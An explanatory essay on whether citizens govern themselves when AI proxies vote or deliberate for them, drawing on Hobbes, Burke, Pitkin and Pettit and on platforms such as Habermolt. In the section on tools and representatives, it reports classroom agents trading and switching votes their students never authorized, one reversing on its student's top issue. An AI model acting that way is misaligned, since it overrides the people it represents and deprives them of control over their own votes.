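# Whether acting through AI proxies can count as self-government

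## AI proxies, representation and the question of self-government

An AI proxy is an AI agent that takes part in a collective decision in the name of one person. It learns the person's views, usually by interviewing her, and then argues, bargains or votes for her, often while she is doing something else. The person it acts for is its *principal*, the word lawyers and political theorists use for anyone who has someone else act in their name. The company or public body that builds and runs the model behind the proxy is the *provider*.

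Proposals for AI proxies start from the problem that laws cover far more subjects than anyone has time to study. The usual solution has been to elect representatives. If each citizen had a proxy, everyone could in principle have a say on every bill, but it is less clear that they would be governing themselves. People govern themselves when they in some sense make the collective decisions that bind them, and the dispute over AI proxies is largely about what that sense is. Any decision a citizen's chosen agent makes in her name might count as hers. Or a decision might count as hers only if she makes it herself, or if she and her fellow citizens work it out by talking to one another.

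### How an AI proxy works

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which proxies divided a budget among AI safety priorities.

An AI proxy first interviews the person it represents. Anthis and colleagues have the agent question her about the topic before the group discussion opens, so that she states her own view before anyone else's can sway it. Habermolt's agents also interview their users, and the model selects what to keep in a profile, a plain text document that Low and colleagues call the memory. The agent uses the same document in every deliberation it joins.

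When a new question comes up, the model reads it along with the user's profile and writes a short opinion stating how she would see the matter. If she has never addressed the subject, the model has to infer what she would say from what she has said, and it fills gaps in the profile with general patterns from its training. Most disputes about AI proxies arise from this step.

Once the agents on Habermolt have their positions, they draft statements that the whole group might accept. Each agent then ranks all the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the experiment, the proxies argue in rounds instead. Each sends one text-only message per round under an alias, because speaking time in human groups tends to depend on status and gender. A separate AI agent drafts the policy and revises it as the rounds go on.

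Whether the principal hears about any of this beforehand depends on the settings. A Habermolt user chooses how often her agent looks for new deliberations. The agent then joins those for which the model rates its memory of her as sufficient, without consulting her at the time. Low and colleagues note that users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents contribute to. She can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her again on that topic. Afterwards she can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking, and a weekly email shows her the recent action that a second AI model rates as most likely to have misrepresented her. A principal who leaves her agent to itself therefore gives her views in an interview before the decision and may correct the agent afterwards, but she is absent when the decision is made.

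### Advisers, mediators and candidates

That absence distinguishes the proxy from several similar things. A voting adviser is software that tells a person which party or proposal best fits her opinions and leaves the vote to her. The two can share nearly all their components, including the interview and the profile, and a designer can turn one into the other by changing who casts the vote.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, mediates between people who are all taking part. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied legitimate law to reasoned exchange among citizens. Participants write down their opinions on a question, a language model drafts a statement that the group might share, the participants criticize the draft, and the model revises it. In a large British study, people often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.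 Participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. Anthis and colleagues distinguish AI mediators from AI proxies on this basis. With a mediator, every contribution must come from a human at the moment the group needs it, a requirement that a proxy removes. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a game-theoretical paper of 2025, also distinguishes AI that assists a group from AI that stands in for a member. It further distinguishes AI proxies, which are created for the voter, from the already existing representatives to whom voters hand their votes in ordinary proxy voting.

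Unlike a personal proxy, an AI candidate for office would act for everybody at once if elected. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* gives two examples, a chatbot named Alisa that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018 and SAM, a bot developed in New Zealand with similar intentions. Voters could question such bots about their positions, but none had won an election when Lechterman wrote. A principal who dislikes her proxy can, at least in principle, change it without asking anyone, but a voter could end up governed by an AI candidate she voted against.

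### From augmented democracy to working systems

The idea of software agents as political representatives predates the language models that now drive them. Anthis and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper on mobile agents for "e-democracy" and a 2007 study that coined the word "deliberationware". Most later work cites César Hidalgo's version, *augmented democracy*, which he presented in a 2018 TED talk.

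In the talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, as transcribed on Amara, Hidalgo put median turnout in presidential elections over thirty years at 67 percent, and turnout in the latest election for mayor of New York at 24 percent. He considered direct democracy, with citizens voting on every bill, naive because the House of Representatives had considered more than 6,000 bills in a single Congress and the Senate more than 3,000. Better means of communication would not help, he argued, because the limit is cognitive bandwidth, his term for the number of matters a person can attend to. He therefore proposed giving each citizen a software representative, so that a senate could have as many senators as there are citizens. A citizen would train hers on her reading habits, her social media or psychological tests, choose an algorithm from an open market to predict her votes, and check how it was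 doing. If she liked the results, she could leave it on "autopilot". She could also have it ask her before every decision, or choose something in between.

Hidalgo's written answers, published as *Augmented Democracy*, are more cautious than his talk. In them, a digital twin, his term for a personalized virtual representation of a human, may either inform a decision or make it, so his idea covers advisers as well as proxies. He asks only for unofficial experiments with non-binding results, and he thinks the technology of the day is not ready to produce competent twins. He also denies that the aim was ever to hand the democratic process over to a senate of digital twins, which fits poorly with the senate he described in the talk. He remarks that if every citizen's twin simply copied the votes of her member of Congress, the result would be exactly the democracy Americans have now. Other uses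 of proxies can be compared by how far they depart from that arrangement.

Language models removed part of the technical obstacle. Hidalgo and two colleagues fine-tuned several of them on Brazilians' choices among policy proposals, then tested how well the models predicted choices they had not seen. This work opens *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the dissertation of one of those colleagues, Gudiño-Rosero (2026). Habermolt has since made proxies available to the public, and had 159 agents and 140 deliberations by May 2026. The platform is small and produces consensus statements, and the proxies in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues likewise made no law. A proxy whose vote counts towards a binding decision is still a thought experiment.

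### The lead pipes

Suppose a state lets its citizens vote on bills through AI proxies. One citizen has told her proxy that she opposes new taxes. A new bill would raise water charges to pay for replacing lead pipes. She has never discussed pipes, water or public health with her proxy, and it must vote tonight.

Only one sentence in the profile is relevant, and it doesn't settle how the proxy should vote. She may or may not consider a water charge a tax. Her reasons also matter, and the proxy doesn't have them. If she opposes taxes because money is short at home, a higher water bill hurts her just as much, and the proxy should probably vote no. If she thinks governments waste what they collect, she might accept a charge that pays for a specific project. And if she has a small child and an old house, she might stop thinking about taxes once she heard the word "lead". The proxy can vote either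 way, abstain, or try to reach her and risk getting no answer in time.

Political theory's terms for acting through a representative come mostly by way of Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing, most simply, as making present again what is literally absent. *Authorization* is the act by which a principal gives another the right to act in her name. *Accountability* is the representative's duty to answer to the principal afterwards, backed by the principal's power to dismiss or correct the representative. However her AI proxy votes, the citizen authorized it when she set it up, and she can hold it to account by rewriting its profile or closing it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that these formal terms can be used to judge whether a representative holds the position legitimately and whether anyone can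 sanction it, but they provide no standard for how well it behaves.

Accountability can also mean, more softly, that representatives explain their reasons. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, distinguishes this from punishing them, and argues that punishment matters less when people choose a representative who already shares their aims. The interview supplies only a little of what goes into an AI proxy, and the provider supplies the rest, so tailoring a proxy through an interview does not guarantee such a match.

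The other pair of terms, *delegate* and *trustee*, describes how a representative acts. A delegate follows the principal's instructions or known wishes, while a trustee uses independent judgment about what is best for the principal or the public. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, was the leading advocate of the trustee model. Pitkin traces his confidence in it to his belief that interests are objective and exist apart from anyone's opinion of them. If that is right, a representative may know a voter's interest better than the voter does. A proxy acting as a trustee could reason that safe water is good for the citizen, whatever she has said about taxes, and vote yes.

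Pitkin describes several positions between the two, and they would have the proxy do different things tonight. On the strictest mandate view, a representative may act only on explicit instructions, so the proxy should abstain because it has none about this bill. A milder version allows some discretion but requires the representative to consult the principal before doing anything new or controversial, so the proxy would have to wake her. A still milder version lets the representative do what he thinks his constituents would want until they tell him otherwise, so the proxy would have to guess what she would want. Habermolt's agents work in roughly this way when their users leave them alone.

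Pitkin also denied that representing someone means copying her. In her example, Jones is bad with numbers and sends a representative to a financial conference. The representative knows that Jones would give up on the figures and probably decide wrongly, but nobody thinks the representative should do the same. This makes it difficult to judge AI proxies the way researchers tend to, by *fidelity*, which is how closely a proxy's choices match those its principal would have made. Low and colleagues cite a formal version by Jarrett and colleagues, in which a good digital representative leads the group to the same outcome as if the human had taken part herself. Suppose a tired citizen would have read only as far as "raise water charges" and voted no. A proxy with perfect fidelity would also vote no, though she might reasonably have hoped it would read the whole bill. But if the standard is what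 she would want on reflection, there is no actual choice of hers to check the proxy against, and the proxy becomes less like a delegate and more like a trustee.

### What would be missing

The citizen might stay up, read the bill and vote for the pipes, or she might sleep while her proxy votes for them. The tally and the law are the same either way. Someone who values a procedure only for its results, or *instrumentally*, has no reason to prefer that she vote herself. Someone who thinks taking part also has *non-instrumental value*, meaning value apart from its results, may think something is missing when the proxy votes, even though nothing went wrong. Arguments for democracy in general divide the same way. As Lechterman sets them out, they rest either on the good outcomes democracy tends to bring or on something in the process itself, such as citizens' equal standing.

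The benefits of political participation to the citizen herself are easily mistaken for non-instrumental ones. If reading the bill teaches her something about lead, or makes her a more patient neighbour, those are still results of taking part. A proxy that left her ignorant would be worse on instrumental grounds alone. The stronger, non-instrumental claim is that her taking part would matter even if she learned nothing and changed nothing.

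Four positions on the citizen and her proxy follow from these distinctions.

- She governs herself if she freely authorized the proxy and can withdraw the authorization, whichever way it votes on the pipes.
- She governs herself only while she keeps real control, so that she can see what the proxy does, correct it and overrule it.
- She governs herself only if she takes part in person, because a law she had no hand in making is not her own, even if she would have voted for it.
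- She governs herself only together with other citizens, by exchanging reasons with them before they decide, and proxies that exchange arguments in the citizens' absence cannot do this for them.

Which of these views looks most plausible depends partly on two factual questions. The first is whether AI proxies decide as their principals would on subjects the two have never discussed. If they nearly always do, citizens need little trust to rely on simple authorization. If they often don't, much depends on whether people notice and step in. The second is whether people care about taking part even when it doesn't change the result. Experiments can test this, but they can't show whether people should care.

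## The view that a proxy the citizen authorizes is enough

The least demanding view is that the citizen governs herself no matter how her proxy votes on the pipes, as long as she freely chose to have it and can withdraw it.

1. Citizens of a representative democracy govern themselves, although they make almost none of its laws in person.
2. They do so because they authorize other people to make laws in their name.
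3. A citizen who picks and instructs her own AI proxy also authorizes an agent to act in her name, and does so at least as fully as a voter who shares a legislator with tens of thousands of others.
4. She therefore governs herself when her proxy votes.

Rousseau would have rejected the first step, since he denied that people who elect representatives govern themselves. Most critics of AI proxies don't want to go that far, because they would have to say the same of citizens in nearly every existing democracy. They have to find the fault in a later step, most naturally the second, which needs an account of how a person's permission makes someone else's act her own.

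### Authors and actors

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave such an account in 1651, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. He borrowed the idea from the theatre, where an actor speaks words that belong to someone else. A representative is an actor in this sense, and the person who owns his words and deeds is their author. The author gives the actor authority, which is the right to do an act. If the actor makes an agreement with that authority, it binds the author as much as if she had made it herself. On this account, the proxy's vote belongs to the citizen just as a contract signed by her lawyer does, even if she was asleep when the proxy voted.

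Hobbes also held that the actor binds the author as far as his commission goes, "but no farther". People who give authority "without stint" own everything their representative does, while people who restrict it own only what they commissioned him to do. It isn't obvious which kind of authority a person gives when she sets up an AI proxy. Habermolt's agents, for instance, have no list of permitted subjects. If that amounts to unlimited authority, the citizen owns her proxy's vote on the pipes. But if she authorized the proxy to act only on what she told it, she may not own that vote, because she told it nothing about pipes.

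Hobbes held that an actor with no real authority is himself the author of the agreement he makes, so he alone must answer for it. A lawyer can answer for an agreement, but software can't, because it has no money to lose and no obligations to keep. The responsibility would presumably fall on the software's provider, which the citizen never appointed to represent her.

Authorizing a proxy also falls short when the proxy loses. Suppose it votes no and the water charge passes anyway. The citizen's authorization makes her the author of the no vote, but not yet of the law. Hobbes dealt with this by having every member of the multitude authorize the whole assembly, so that the voice of its majority counts as the voice of all. In a society run by AI proxies, each citizen would likewise have to accept the assembly of proxies and its voting rule as well as her own proxy, and people who dislike the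 whole idea might accept neither. Elected legislatures face a version of this problem too, but they have had longer to gain acceptance.

Hobbes used his account to defend absolute rule, which ought to worry anyone who uses it to defend democracy. His subjects authorize a sovereign once, without limit, and from then on everything he does counts as their own act. Pitkin objected that authorization happens before the representing starts. If representation consists only of authorization, nobody can represent anyone well or badly. On that view, a proxy that tossed a coin on every bill it was authorized to vote on would represent the citizen as fully as one that studied the bills.

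Defenders of proxies can fairly reply that self-government never required governing well. A voter who picks a candidate for their looks still governs himself, so a citizen who authorizes a poor proxy should too. But the voter picked the candidate himself, whereas the proxy's choice counts as the citizen's only through what she authorized. The reply therefore works only if it is clear what she authorized.

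### A representative for each citizen

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders compare AI proxies to elected legislators. They argue that representative democracy exists because citizens can't all be in the room for every decision, so a better stand-in would extend the practice rather than break with it. Legislators know very little about the people they act for. A voter chooses between a few candidates, each with a position on a few prominent issues, and the winner has to work out the rest. The voter has probably told her legislator nothing about a water charge, for example.

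Schneier and Sanders imagine a personal AI that learns a citizen's views from her voting history and from talking to her. It would need to consult her on a new question only if those views didn't clearly settle it. Because software can read hundreds of measures, a ballot could contain that many, and each could offer more choices than yes and no. In the most radical version, millions of proxies form a legislature that debates and votes. A person whose party always loses in her district would then have a representative in the legislature, which she lacks now. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that all this is speculative and depends on a great deal of trust. For now, they want AI that helps people take part.

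Advocates of giving each citizen a bot as her political delegate describe this as a return to direct democracy. That description is odd if the bots do the voting, and whether it can be right depends on whether a proxy counts as a representative.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a narrower use in mind, mainly in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on how to run shared funds or software. In a February 2026 post, which Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* summarizes, he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian. He proposes instead that each member have a personal agent that follows the member's own values, handles most votes and sends the important or unclear ones back to the member.

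These proposals make a good case that authorizing a proxy is at least as full an act of authorization as voting for a legislator. The citizen can get the representative she wants without winning a majority, tell it her views one subject at a time, and dismiss it without waiting for an election. The proxy compares less well after it is authorized. A legislator's votes are usually public, and journalists, rivals and constituents watch them, which benefits even voters who ignore politics. If a citizen's private proxy goes wrong, she may be the only person who could notice. A more demanding view requires that she keep enough control after authorizing the proxy.

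### What people can already hand over

Voting through someone else is an old and common practice, and its rules show how much voting people have so far been willing to let others do for them. In Great Britain, a voter who can't get to the polling station for reasons such as travel, work or disability can appoint a proxy to vote for her. Since the Elections Act 2022, one person may act as proxy for at most four others, of whom no more than two may be ordinary voters living at home. The rest must be registered as overseas or service voters. Voters in France don't need a reason to appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a registered voter and may hold only one appointment made in France, plus one made abroad. In the Netherlands, a voter can sign her polling card over to another voter, who may cast at most two such votes and must cast them together with his own.

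Nobody thinks a British voter stops governing herself when her sister votes as her proxy. This gives the authorization argument only limited support, because the voter usually knows the candidates and tells her sister which one to choose. She delegates only the casting of the vote. Ballot secrecy prevents her from checking that her sister obeyed, and the law relies on her having picked someone she trusts. The law also caps how many people one proxy can vote on behalf of, which stops anyone from collecting a large block of votes. A provider whose model voted on behalf of a million citizens would hold no votes in its own name, but it would be in a position that these caps exist to prevent.

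Some reformers would let people hand over the decision as well. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct voting and proxy voting*, defends what he calls voluntary delegation, in which each citizen may vote directly on any issue or pass her vote on that issue to anyone she chooses, and may take it back at any time. The idea goes back at least to 1969, when the economist James C. Miller III proposed that citizens vote on legislation by computer or delegate to a person of their choice. A Swedish project called Demoex later won a municipal council seat for a representative who voted according to online polls, and Pirate Parties in Germany and elsewhere adopted the version known as liquid democracy.

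Green-Armytage argues from two principles, that citizens have a right to vote on collective decisions and that they have a right to delegate that vote and revoke the delegation. He also models when delegating helps. A voter's values and interests give her a true position on an issue, *p*. Because she is not fully informed, she misjudges which vote expresses it by an error *e*, so if she votes directly, she votes *p* + *e*. Her loss is the squared distance between her true position and the vote cast, whether by her or by her delegate. If she votes directly, the loss is *e*².

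Suppose citizens are voting on a water charge, on a scale from 0 to 10. Knowing all the facts, one citizen would choose 6 based on her values, but she knows little about pipes and would vote 3. If her loss is the squared distance between the vote and 6, it is 9. If she lets a well-informed friend who favors 7 vote for her, her loss falls to 1. In the model, an extra option can only help, because voters use it only when they expect it to express their views more accurately.

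This model also fits an AI proxy, except that the proxy has to estimate the voter's values, whereas a voter choosing a human delegate has to estimate the delegate's. Even if the proxy analyzes the bill perfectly, it may vote 1 because her profile lists her as disliking taxes, for a loss of 25. Green-Armytage's result assumes that voters know how reliable each of their options is. A citizen who overestimates how well the proxy represents her values can end up worse off with it than without it, even though she chose it freely.

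### Shareholders

Proxies of this kind may first come into practical use in shareholder voting. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote at company meetings without knowing much about what the investors want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that would learn her preferences from questions and open-ended answers, then estimate the probability that she would support a given proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighting each by the investor's share of the fund. It could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

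This proposal's designers have not yet run a trial with real funds. They see shareholder voting as a test bed for politics, and in some respects it is, since it has many voters with little at stake individually and a stream of proposals that few of them read. But an investor who dislikes how her fund votes can usually switch to another, so by staying she continues to consent in a small way, whereas a citizen who dislikes the assembly of proxies would have to emigrate. Fund votes are also weighted by money invested, so a trial couldn't test the claim that proxies would make citizens more equal.

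### Scarce attention and lost influence

The usual argument for handing over decisions is Hidalgo's, that nobody has the attention to make them all. Green-Armytage points out that people who learned everything they could about every political issue could do little else, and would duplicate one another's work on a huge scale. Buterin has seen the problem in DAOs. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, he thinks that if people must decide something every week, they participate excitedly for the first month, then lose the will to take part and even to stay informed.

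All of this is plausible, and it shows that most people must leave most decisions to someone, but not that they still govern themselves when they do. Elected politicians and voting advisers also save people attention. The argument from attention can show that it is hopeless to demand personal participation in everything, and that anyone who finds proxies unacceptable should say what else busy people are to do.

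Instructing a proxy takes attention too. Several large fund managers now let small investors choose among ready-made voting policies, which takes about as little work as instructing a proxy can. Fulay and colleagues report that 2 percent of eligible investors opted in to Vanguard's pilot. People might find a conversation with an AI more inviting than a menu, and they may care more about their laws than their index funds, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI proxies, but it does suggest that many of them would act on thin or outdated instructions. A teacher at Stanford's business school whose students trained voting agents in class raised the same worry in the newsletter Free Systems. He suspects that getting people to update their agents regularly would be harder still, and that they might come to see it as a chore, like a forced software update.

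According to the argument from lost influence, people who decline a proxy would lose influence to those who accept one. Fulay and colleagues note that activist investors and the firms that advise on voting gain disproportionate influence when most small shareholders abstain, as do small, motivated groups when election turnout is low. If proxies made it easy to vote on everything, legislatures and election offices could put far more to the vote, and people without proxies would fall behind. Suppose 1,000 people face 300 measures a year. Six hundred have proxies that vote on every measure, and the other 400 each find time to vote on 15. The average measure then draws 600 proxy votes and 20 personal ones, so the 40 percent of people without proxies cast about 3 percent of the votes.

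An individual in that position has a strong reason to get a proxy, even a mediocre one. But the argument fits badly with the view it supports. On that view, the citizen governs herself because she authorizes her proxy *freely*, but here she authorizes it because she would otherwise have almost no influence. The argument also ignores the possibility that people could choose to hold fewer votes. The economist Martin Shubik raised a related problem in 1970, in response to Miller's plan for voting by computer. He worried that politics would speed up until people who read and think about it had no time to influence those who merely vote. His remedy, as Green-Armytage recounts it, was to put every referendum to the public twice, at least six weeks apart. Under that rule, the citizen could miss the first vote on the pipes and still read the bill before the second.

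### Tool or representative

If an AI proxy is a tool, we don't need a theory of representation to explain how a citizen votes through it. A person who votes with a pencil or a postal ballot votes directly, and perhaps a person who votes with a language model does too. A legislature of bots could then accurately be called a direct democracy, and the authorization argument wouldn't need its second step.

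Sometimes a proxy carries out a decision the citizen has already made, as when she tells it to vote against any bill that raises the rate of income tax and such a bill comes up. Green-Armytage draws a similar line for human delegates. In the system he prefers, the voter copies her delegate's vote onto her own ballot and then casts it herself, so the delegate gives her information. He contrasts this with handing the delegate a "blank check".

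Some other uses require the proxy to use judgment. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* separates the parts of a political system that follow fixed rules from the parts where agents, human or machine, decide although the answer isn't clear. The water charge belongs to the second group, since the profile leaves open whether it is a tax. Unlike a pencil, the model has to interpret the citizen, and two models given the same profile might interpret her differently.

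Proxies can also bargain on a citizen's behalf. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the teachers of the Stanford course put their thirty students' agents into a simulated legislature to vote on three contested shareholder proposals. Each agent had a hundred tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens to buy votes on the other two. Nobody had told it to do this, and the student was delighted. Another agent changed sides, for no clear reason, on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents spent tokens bribing others that already agreed with them.

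This was a classroom exercise with play money, and the teachers say the clever trade might have been a fluke. Still, it is hard to describe any of these agents as tools, because they made their own choices on matters their principals had not discussed with them. In Hobbes's terms they were actors, and both students could reasonably ask whether they had ever authorized selling or switching a vote. The same proxy can therefore be a tool on one bill and a representative on the next, and the citizen may not know which it was.

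### Burke and the pipes

Once a proxy has to use judgment, it faces the old dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows instructions, or a trustee, who uses his own judgment. The most famous statement of the trustee view is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 just after he won a seat in Parliament. The other winning candidate had told voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke answered that a representative should give his constituents' wishes great weight but owes them his judgment as well as his hard work. He objected that instructions are settled before the debate, so "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", and those who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

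If the citizen's proxy acts as a delegate, it looks for an instruction, finds "opposes new taxes", and has to decide whether a water charge is one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who also have to apply words written earlier to cases that nobody foresaw. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought rule-makers are handicapped because they don't know what facts will turn up and haven't settled what they want in situations they never pictured. The citizen has both handicaps, since she didn't know the bill was coming and has probably never considered how much she would pay to get rid of lead.

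A longer interview would help with pipes only if someone had thought to ask about them. One student in the Stanford class tried to prepare his agent for new questions by teaching it frameworks instead of answers. His framework for emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent not to apply it to ESG, the investors' label for environmental, social and governance criteria. He expected the agent to do well on anything that fitted one of his frameworks and badly on everything else. The water charge would fit two frameworks at once, taxes and health, and they would support opposite votes. If the proxy picks one, it is no longer just following instructions, but if it abstains whenever this happens, the citizen loses her vote on the questions she hasn't thought about, and most people haven't thought about most questions.

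As a trustee, the proxy can vote for safe water regardless of what the citizen's profile says about taxes. But Burke's reasons for trusting a trustee mostly depend on what kind of person the trustee is and the setting in which he deliberates. Burke described his conscience and judgment as a trust from Providence and held himself answerable for any abuse of it. He expected to hear the debate. He also did not regard himself as Bristol's advocate, and told the voters that Parliament was not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests" but the assembly of one nation with one interest.

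An AI proxy that followed Burke's view of representation would vote for what it judged best for everybody, even against the person it represented. A million proxies running on the same model would probably reach much the same judgment, so authorizing each one separately would add nothing to electing a single program. A personal proxy is worth having only if it is partial to the person it represents in a way Burke thought a member of Parliament should not be.

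Fulay and colleagues propose a middle course between the two. Their representatives would begin as delegates, predicting how the investor would vote, and might later predict how she would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. They connect this with extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the choices people would make if they were better informed and more rational. The idea is attractive because the standard is still the citizen's own judgment, yet the proxy can read the bill for her. But there are many possible better-informed versions of her. One has read about lead poisoning, another has read about cost overruns at the water company, and someone has to decide which one should count as her. Fulay and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that the AI show people the conclusions it predicts they would reach and let them confirm or reject each one.

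The Stanford teachers quote Burke on the same problem. They found that they and their students were unsure what they thought on many issues, and that an agent then has to interpret a person's values without replacing them with its own. Sometimes this went well, as when one agent proposed a principle its student had never stated, that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions, and he recognized it as exactly right. In other cases it felt more as though the AI was doing the thinking for them.

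The authorization view faces a dilemma because explicit instructions don't cover new questions, and the more the proxy relies on its own judgment to answer them, the less the answers are the citizen's. The best reply is that elected representatives face the same dilemma and people still call the result self-government. This is partly right. Voters who elect a trustee know that he has his own opinions and can authorize him on that understanding. A citizen could authorize an AI trustee in the same way. But she couldn't authorize a trustee while believing that she was only sending a messenger, and a proxy presented as knowing her preferences as well as she does makes that mistake more likely. Even Burke's constituents, who had heard him explain his views on judgment, turned against him when he acted on them. By 1780 he could not win in Bristol and withdrew from the poll, according to the editor's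 commentary in *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*.

Schneier and Sanders, like Buterin, would have the proxy ask when it is unsure. This is sensible, and each citizen could decide how often she wants to be asked, but the dilemma remains. If the proxy asks about every new question, it won't save her the time it was supposed to. If it asks rarely, it has to judge which questions are clear, and it will sometimes be confident and wrong. For example, a proxy that had classified the water charge as a tax issue would not have known to ask her about it.

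The same chapter of Hobbes also allows for approval after the fact. He wrote that children and people who have lost their reason can't authorize what a guardian does for them unless they later recover their reason and judge the act reasonable. The citizen is neither a child nor someone who has lost her reason, but she said nothing about lead pipes, and she too can approve the proxy's vote afterwards. If she reads its reasons and agrees with them, the vote has in a fair sense become hers. If she disagrees, the vote has already counted, and if she never reads them, she won't find out whether she agrees.

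## The view that citizens must keep control of the proxy

A more demanding view than simple authorization holds that a citizen's permission counts only while she can see what the proxy does in her name, contest it, correct it and withdraw her permission. On this view, the citizen did not govern herself on the night of the vote on the pipes, even though she chose the proxy freely, and approving the vote afterward would not change that.

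The most developed case for this kind of control concerns states. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be free even when a state forces them to obey its laws, because the state does not subject them to anyone's will as long as they share equally in control over those in power.

### Kind masters

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic and its later admirers. On this view, a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere at will in her basic choices. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, cites Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, who thought that a man serving the gentlest master was as much a slave as one serving the worst. The subjects of a reliably virtuous ruler would also be unfree,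 because they would depend on the ruler's virtue, which can lapse.

On Pettit's argument, an AI proxy can vote faithfully without being under its principal's control. Suppose a proxy votes exactly as its principal would have voted on every bill for ten years, but its provider could have changed those votes at any time without her knowing. By Pettit's standard, she did not control the votes and was only lucky that they matched her wishes.

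Pettit also thinks that people can consent to an arrangement and still be dominated in it. His example is the slave contract in ancient Rome, by which a foreigner might more or less voluntarily become a slave in order to live in the city. A citizen who authorizes a proxy "without stint", in Hobbes's phrase, makes a much milder bargain of the same kind.

People might also consent by staying when they are free to leave. Pettit allows that this could work in principle, but people can't leave a state unless another will take them, and every state might dominate its members. Closing an account with a proxy provider is easier than emigrating. But if each of three large providers can rewrite its model whenever it likes, a citizen who switches from one to another is still subject to the same power.

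Pettit argues that someone can hold power over you without dominating you, and gives the example of a friend who keeps your passport. You travel abroad on impulse more than you can afford, so you tell the friend to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday night and he refuses, he interferes with you, but on your terms. An AI proxy could hold your vote in the same way. But the friend's instructions cover only when to return a passport, while a proxy's cover any matter a legislature might take up.

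### Control over the whole procedure

Pettit does not require citizens to vote on every law. In a keynote handout, Pettit (2024) notes that the Greeks called Athens democratic because ordinary people controlled it, although it held hardly any elections. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he thinks people who had to vote on everything would come to see politics as a chore. His view therefore leaves room for representatives, and perhaps for AI ones.

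Pettit sets out his requirements in the book's chapter *Democratic control*. People's influence on government must push in a direction they find acceptable, and it must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Individualized influence requires that individuals can contest decisions themselves. Unconditioned influence does not depend on anyone's goodwill, which for Pettit requires a citizenry ready to resist. Efficacious influence has a real effect, which requires protecting the channels of influence from private lobbies and from the distortions of electoral pressure.

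Giving everyone a proxy seems like a good way to individualize influence, though this is less clear when a citizen wants to contest what her proxy did. The other requirements are harder to meet. If a company or ministry can alter or switch off the proxy, the citizen has influence only as long as whoever controls it chooses not to interfere. When a company with its own interests in legislation runs the proxy, it also becomes part of the channel of influence that Pettit wants to protect from lobbies.

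Controlling one's own proxy would not be enough for self-government either. In Pettit's account, people who make a collective decision must settle the options and the method of choosing as well as the choice itself. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) illustrates how much the method can matter with seven voters who rank three options. Four of them rank A first, then B, then C. Two rank B first, then C, then A, and one ranks C first, then B, then A. If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 8 points and B wins with 9. Seven Habermolt users could each control their own agent completely and still have the result depend on a voting rule that somebody else chose.

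Pettit considers and rejects a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever the citizens might wish. He thinks even an ideal robot could not keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's sense of their interests changed. This objection seems weaker against AI proxies, which can interview their principals as often as the principals allow. His other objection, which applies fully to a legislature of proxies, is that somebody has to introduce the robot, and unless people can later decide whether to keep it, they live under the will of whoever introduced it.

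Pettit tests whether people have enough control over the state by asking how they can reasonably feel when they lose. If they share control equally, someone who loses a decision can put it down to tough luck, as she would a natural accident, and has no ground for resentment. This test is hard to apply to AI proxies. Suppose a citizen's proxy votes against new water pipes that she wants. If it had too little information about her and misread her views, the vote is something like an accident. If the provider adjusted the model and that changed the vote, she has good reason for resentment. The vote looks the same in both cases, so she can't tell which reaction is appropriate unless she or someone she trusts can find out why the proxy voted as it did.

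### Representatives who don't fear dismissal

Voters can control a legislator by threatening to remove him, or they can choose one who already wants what they want and leave him alone. The terms *delegate* and *trustee* hide this difference. Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, argues that they conflate whose good the representative aims at (everybody's or his own constituents'), whose judgment he relies on, and whether he responds to the threat of sanctions. Each of these three questions has two possible answers, so there are eight kinds of representative instead of two.

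An AI proxy combines the features of a representative in an unusual way. It aims at the good of one citizen, so it is more partial than any legislator. Its judgment comes partly from her profile and partly from the model. It is also about as unresponsive to sanctions as a representative can be, because her power to close the account has no obvious effect on how the model forms an opinion on, say, water charges.

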